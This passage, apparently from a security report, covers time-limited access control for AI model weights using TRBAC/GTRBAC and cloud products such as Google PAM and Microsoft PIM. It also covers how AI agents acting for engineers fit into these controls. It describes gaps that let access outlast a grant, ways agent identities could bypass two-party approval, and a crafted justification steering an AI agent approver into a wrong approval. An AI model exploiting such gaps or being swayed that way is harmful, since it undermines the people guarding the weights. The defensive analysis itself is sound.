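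The number of tests also grows quickly with more users and roles. Each user-role pair can be unassigned, assigned or active. The example's four engineers and three roles make 12 pairs, so there are up to 3¹² = 531,441 combinations before excluding those the policy forbids. Masood and colleagues offer methods that need fewer tests but miss some faults.

The company can get much of the benefit from a few tests of its own. A test account could receive CheckpointReader for two minutes and try to read a dummy checkpoint every ten seconds until well after the expiry. Another test should open a large file just before the expiry and keep reading. Both tests are worth repeating after every software update, and a manual revocation is worth testing too.

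### What current products can express

In Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM), an administrator makes users eligible for a role, and they activate it when they need it. According to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, the administrator can set a maximum activation length of 1 to 24 hours and require a justification and an approver. Eligibility can have start and end dates, but the settings have no recurring windows. An engineer can schedule a single activation to start later, which Microsoft's *Lab 26* suggests doing for work planned for the afternoon. Microsoft also provides commands that create, extend and remove eligible assignments, so a script could copy the rota from the on-call calendar into PIM.

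Some of these settings do less than their names suggest. PIM can require a support ticket number but does not check it against any ticketing system, so Ben could type anything. It can require a company-approved device for activation, but Ben can then use the role from another device unless a separate policy prevents that. Administrators who manage the sign-in policies can also remove the extra checks, and Microsoft advises treating these administrators as highly privileged.

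Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that many environments allow highly privileged roles to stay active for more than four hours. Users can choose a shorter time, but they often leave the setting unchanged. The company should therefore set a short maximum rather than rely on engineers to shorten their own access.

In Google's Privileged Access Manager (PAM), an entitlement defines who may request which roles, the maximum duration of a grant, and who must approve it. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* says that requesters can schedule a grant up to seven days ahead, such as for an on-call shift. A request expires if nobody answers it within 24 hours or by its planned start.

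Administrators can also attach IAM Conditions, tests that Google's permission system applies when someone uses a role. These can check the hour and the day of the week, so the day shift becomes

request.time.getHours("UTC") >= 8 && request.time.getHours("UTC") < 20

In AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a user who takes on a role receives temporary credentials. These last one hour by default, and since 2018 administrators have been able to raise the maximum to 12 hours. AWS policies can compare the time of a request with fixed dates and times but not with an hour of the day, so a script would have to add each shift to the policy separately. AWS also publishes TEAM, an open-source application that adds access requests and approvals.

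Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs on clusters of machines, connects users to roles through role bindings. A binding has no expiry date, so another program has to delete it when the shift ends. If that program fails, the access continues, as it does when a cron job fails.

| Feature | Temporal models | Microsoft PIM | Google PAM | AWS roles | Kubernetes bindings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
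| Recurring windows | TRBAC and GTRBAC | No | Yes, with IAM Conditions | No, fixed dates only | No |
| Maximum activation | GTRBAC | 1 to 24 hours | Set for each entitlement | 1 to 12 hours | None |
| Cumulative limits | GTRBAC | No | No | No | No |
| Triggers | TRBAC and GTRBAC | No, but sends emails | No, but notifications can start other code | No, but logged events can start other code | No |
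| Conflict rules | Priority, then denial wins | None in the role settings | Denial wins | Denial wins | None, because rules only add access |
| Advance checking | Test for ambiguous triggers | List of eligible users | List of requesters and scheduled grants | Policies show who may take a role | List of current bindings |

For weights, the most important feature the four products lack is the cumulative limit. None of them would stop Ada from using two hours of access in each of her 28 shifts.

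Companies already write extra code to connect these products to their rotas. In the forum thread *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*, Damian Sztankowski describes a company that manages cloud systems for many customers. Its on-call engineers can request only one special entitlement, and workflows built in Okta, a separate identity service, control who can request each entitlement.

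Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes a looser arrangement at a marketing software company. Staff need approval from a colleague or manager during business hours, but get full access without it during on-call hours. That may suit a web service that has to be restored quickly. For model weights, it would remove the need for a second person's approval at night, when colleagues are least likely to notice a theft.

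### The example run on Google Cloud

Google PAM fits the example best because it can check the hour of the day. The company would create a CheckpointReader entitlement for each engineer, with a two-hour maximum and a condition covering that engineer's shifts. Ada's condition would combine the hours above with the dates of her four weeks. Ben's would cover 20:00 to 08:00.

The condition stops a grant from working past the end of a shift. If Ben gets a two-hour grant at 07:00 and his shift ends at 08:00, the grant is set to run until 09:00 but stops working at 08:00, so nobody has to remember to shorten it.

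The rest of the schedule needs some code. Google PAM allows two levels of approval, and a program can act as an approver. The first approver can therefore be a script that checks the incident tracker and the logs, and the second can be Chen.

| Requirement | What the product provides | What needs extra code |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, approval and expiry | Entitlement settings | Nothing |
| Access ends with the shift | Time condition | Updating the condition after a swap |
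| Requests only during an incident | Program as first approver | Checking the incident tracker |
| 20 hours per engineer, 40 for the team | Program as first approver | Adding up hours from the logs |
| No release approval after debugging | Program as first approver | Searching the logs for earlier grants |
| Access ends when the run ends | Latest date in the condition | Revoking grants if the run ends early |
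| Emergency stop | Revocation of each grant | Revoking all grants and refusing new ones |

The script should read Google's audit logs, because PAM deletes each grant from its list 30 days after the grant ends. Ada's debugging grant of 4 March would disappear on 3 April, more than three weeks before the run ends. After that date, a script that searched only the PAM list would let her approve a release.

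PAM grants and revokes access by adding and removing entries in the permission lists of cloud resources, and Google Cloud warns that PAM may not work properly if something else changes those entries. For example, Terraform, which sets up cloud systems from configuration files, can delete Ben's access in the middle of a repair if the company uses the mode that overwrites the whole list.

### Sessions that are open when a role closes

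TRBAC checks a role's hours only when a user activates it. If Ada activates ReleaseApprover at 19:55 and the role closes at 20:00, nobody else can activate it after that, but TRBAC does not end Ada's session.

In GTRBAC, disabling a role also ends its activations. Bhatti and colleagues specify that the system first deactivates the role for its users and then disables it. Masood and colleagues apply the same principle to assignments. When Ada's assignment ends, she loses the role and any junior roles she had activated through it.

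A real system can follow GTRBAC only if it can reach everything the user has opened. Four things commonly get in the way.

The first is the token, a piece of data that Ben usually receives when he logs in and that proves who he is or what he may do. If the storage system looks up Ben's permissions at every request, removing them is enough. If it relies on the token alone, Ben keeps his access until the token expires. AWS role credentials have a similar weakness. Taking away Ben's right to assume a role does not cancel credentials he already has, so an administrator must also add a rule that denies access to sessions started before a given time. That rule cuts off everyone who was using the role, including engineers with a good reason to use it.

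Open files and connections can also let access continue after a grant ends. On a Unix system, a program that has opened a file can usually go on reading it after the user loses permission. A remote shell stays open until something closes it. If the company has mounted the checkpoint storage on a machine, so that it looks like a local folder, the storage server may check the machine's credentials instead of Ben's. At the end of a grant, the company therefore has to close the shells, stop the programs started from them and disconnect the storage. Killing a debugger while it has paused the training job could stop the whole run, so it is better to warn the engineer 15 minutes before the grant ends and detach the debugger cleanly.

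Clocks are another source of error. Both temporal models have a single clock, but in a cluster each server uses its own. If a storage server's clock is five minutes slow, every grant ends five minutes late there, and a new grant may not work for the first five minutes. Anyone who can change a server's clock can extend their own access, so the engineers on the rota should not have that power.

Finally, changes take time to spread. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* says that PAM needs time both to activate a grant and to remove its roles. PAM also puts a time condition on each grant, which should end access on schedule even if the roles are removed late. The condition doesn't help with an emergency revocation, because it still contains the original end time.

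If a token lasts an hour, changes take five minutes to spread and a clock runs five minutes slow, these delays could together let Ben keep access for 70 minutes after his grant ended. At the example company's outbound limit, he could send out 42 GB in that time. The company can shorten this period by never issuing a token that outlasts its grant and by making the storage system check permissions at each request.

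The permission service can also fail completely. If storage servers refuse all requests until it returns, the training job may not be able to save or load checkpoints. If they allow all requests, an attacker has a reason to crash the service. A reasonable compromise is for servers to cache recent decisions for a few minutes, but never past a grant's expiry. The training job could then survive a short outage without any engineer gaining extra access time.

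### The training job

The training job has its own role, which cannot follow the rota's hours because the job must read a checkpoint to restart after a failure. If that permission ended at 20:00, the job would run until its next failure and then stop. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, it would run for about three hours on average and then be idle for about nine hours every night.

The product limits don't suit the 56-day run either, since one activation in Microsoft PIM lasts at most 24 hours and AWS credentials last at most 12. Companies usually give such jobs short-lived tokens that the system renews automatically. A thief who copies a one-hour token can use it for an hour at most. But the job's right to renew its token is still standing access, and a thief who controls a training machine can get new tokens whenever the job can.

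Some automated systems use expiring grants. Encore's *Just-in-time Access* describes a deployment platform that requests a grant from Google's Privileged Access Manager each time it installs new software. It requests access for as long as it expects to need it, then waits for the grant to become active. Google Cloud recommends the same approach for service accounts, the identities that programs use.

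The training job could use just-in-time access for reading checkpoints. It needs write access throughout the run because it saves a new checkpoint every few minutes, but it reads checkpoints only when it restarts. At Llama 3's failure rate, the job would restart about 435 times in 56 days. If each restart came with a 15-minute read grant, the job would have read access for about 109 hours instead of 1,344.

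A program would have to approve these grants after checking with the scheduler that the job had really restarted, since no person could approve one every three hours for eight weeks. If each grant took a minute to become active, the run would lose more than seven hours in total, with thousands of expensive processors waiting. The grants would not stop a thief who already controls the training machines, because those machines hold the weights in memory. They mainly help if somebody steals the job's credentials and tries to use them elsewhere. A cheaper way to protect against that is to accept the credentials only from the training machines.

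### AI agents that act for engineers

An engineer may ask an AI agent to investigate a loss spike. TRBAC and GTRBAC need no new concepts for this because both count an autonomous agent as a user, so the agent can have its own assignments, expiry times and activation limits. It is often easier to let the agent work under the engineer's login, but then the agent has every permission in that session, and the logs do not show whether the agent or the engineer read a file.

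Google PAM supports separate identities for agents, and Google Cloud advises letting agents request roles for a particular task instead of holding them permanently. Requesters can also narrow a grant to the roles and resources they need. Ada's agent could request 20 minutes of read access to the last checkpoint before the spike and the first one after it. Agents read quickly, so their grants can be much shorter than those for people.

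GTRBAC could end the agent's access when Ada stops working on the incident:

deactivate IncidentDebugger for Ada → deactivate IncidentDebugger for AdaAgent

This trigger acts only when Ada leaves, so an agent that activates the role a minute later keeps it. The company also needs a condition, like those in X-GTRBAC, that lets the agent activate the role only while Ada has it active.

Giving agents separate identities also lets users get around the earlier rules. If each user may read checkpoints for 20 hours, Ada and her agent have 40 hours between them, which is the whole team's allowance. Ada could have her agent change the weights and then approve the release herself, and a search of the logs for debugging grants to Ada would find nothing. The company has to record which person each agent works for and count the agent's hours and actions as that person's.

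Approval needs the same care, because Google PAM can accept an agent as an approver. If Ada's agent could approve Ada's requests, she would control both the request and the approval, which would defeat two-party control. Agents and scripts are both useful for routine checks, such as whether the incident is open and the engineer has hours left, but an ordinary script is safer because a cleverly written justification might lead an agent to approve a request it should refuse.

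Human approval has limits too, because people who receive dozens of requests a day from agents may become as careless as Anthropic's reviewers of Claude Code's commands appeared to be. The company can let a script approve requests for logs and other less sensitive data, and send only requests involving the weights to a person.
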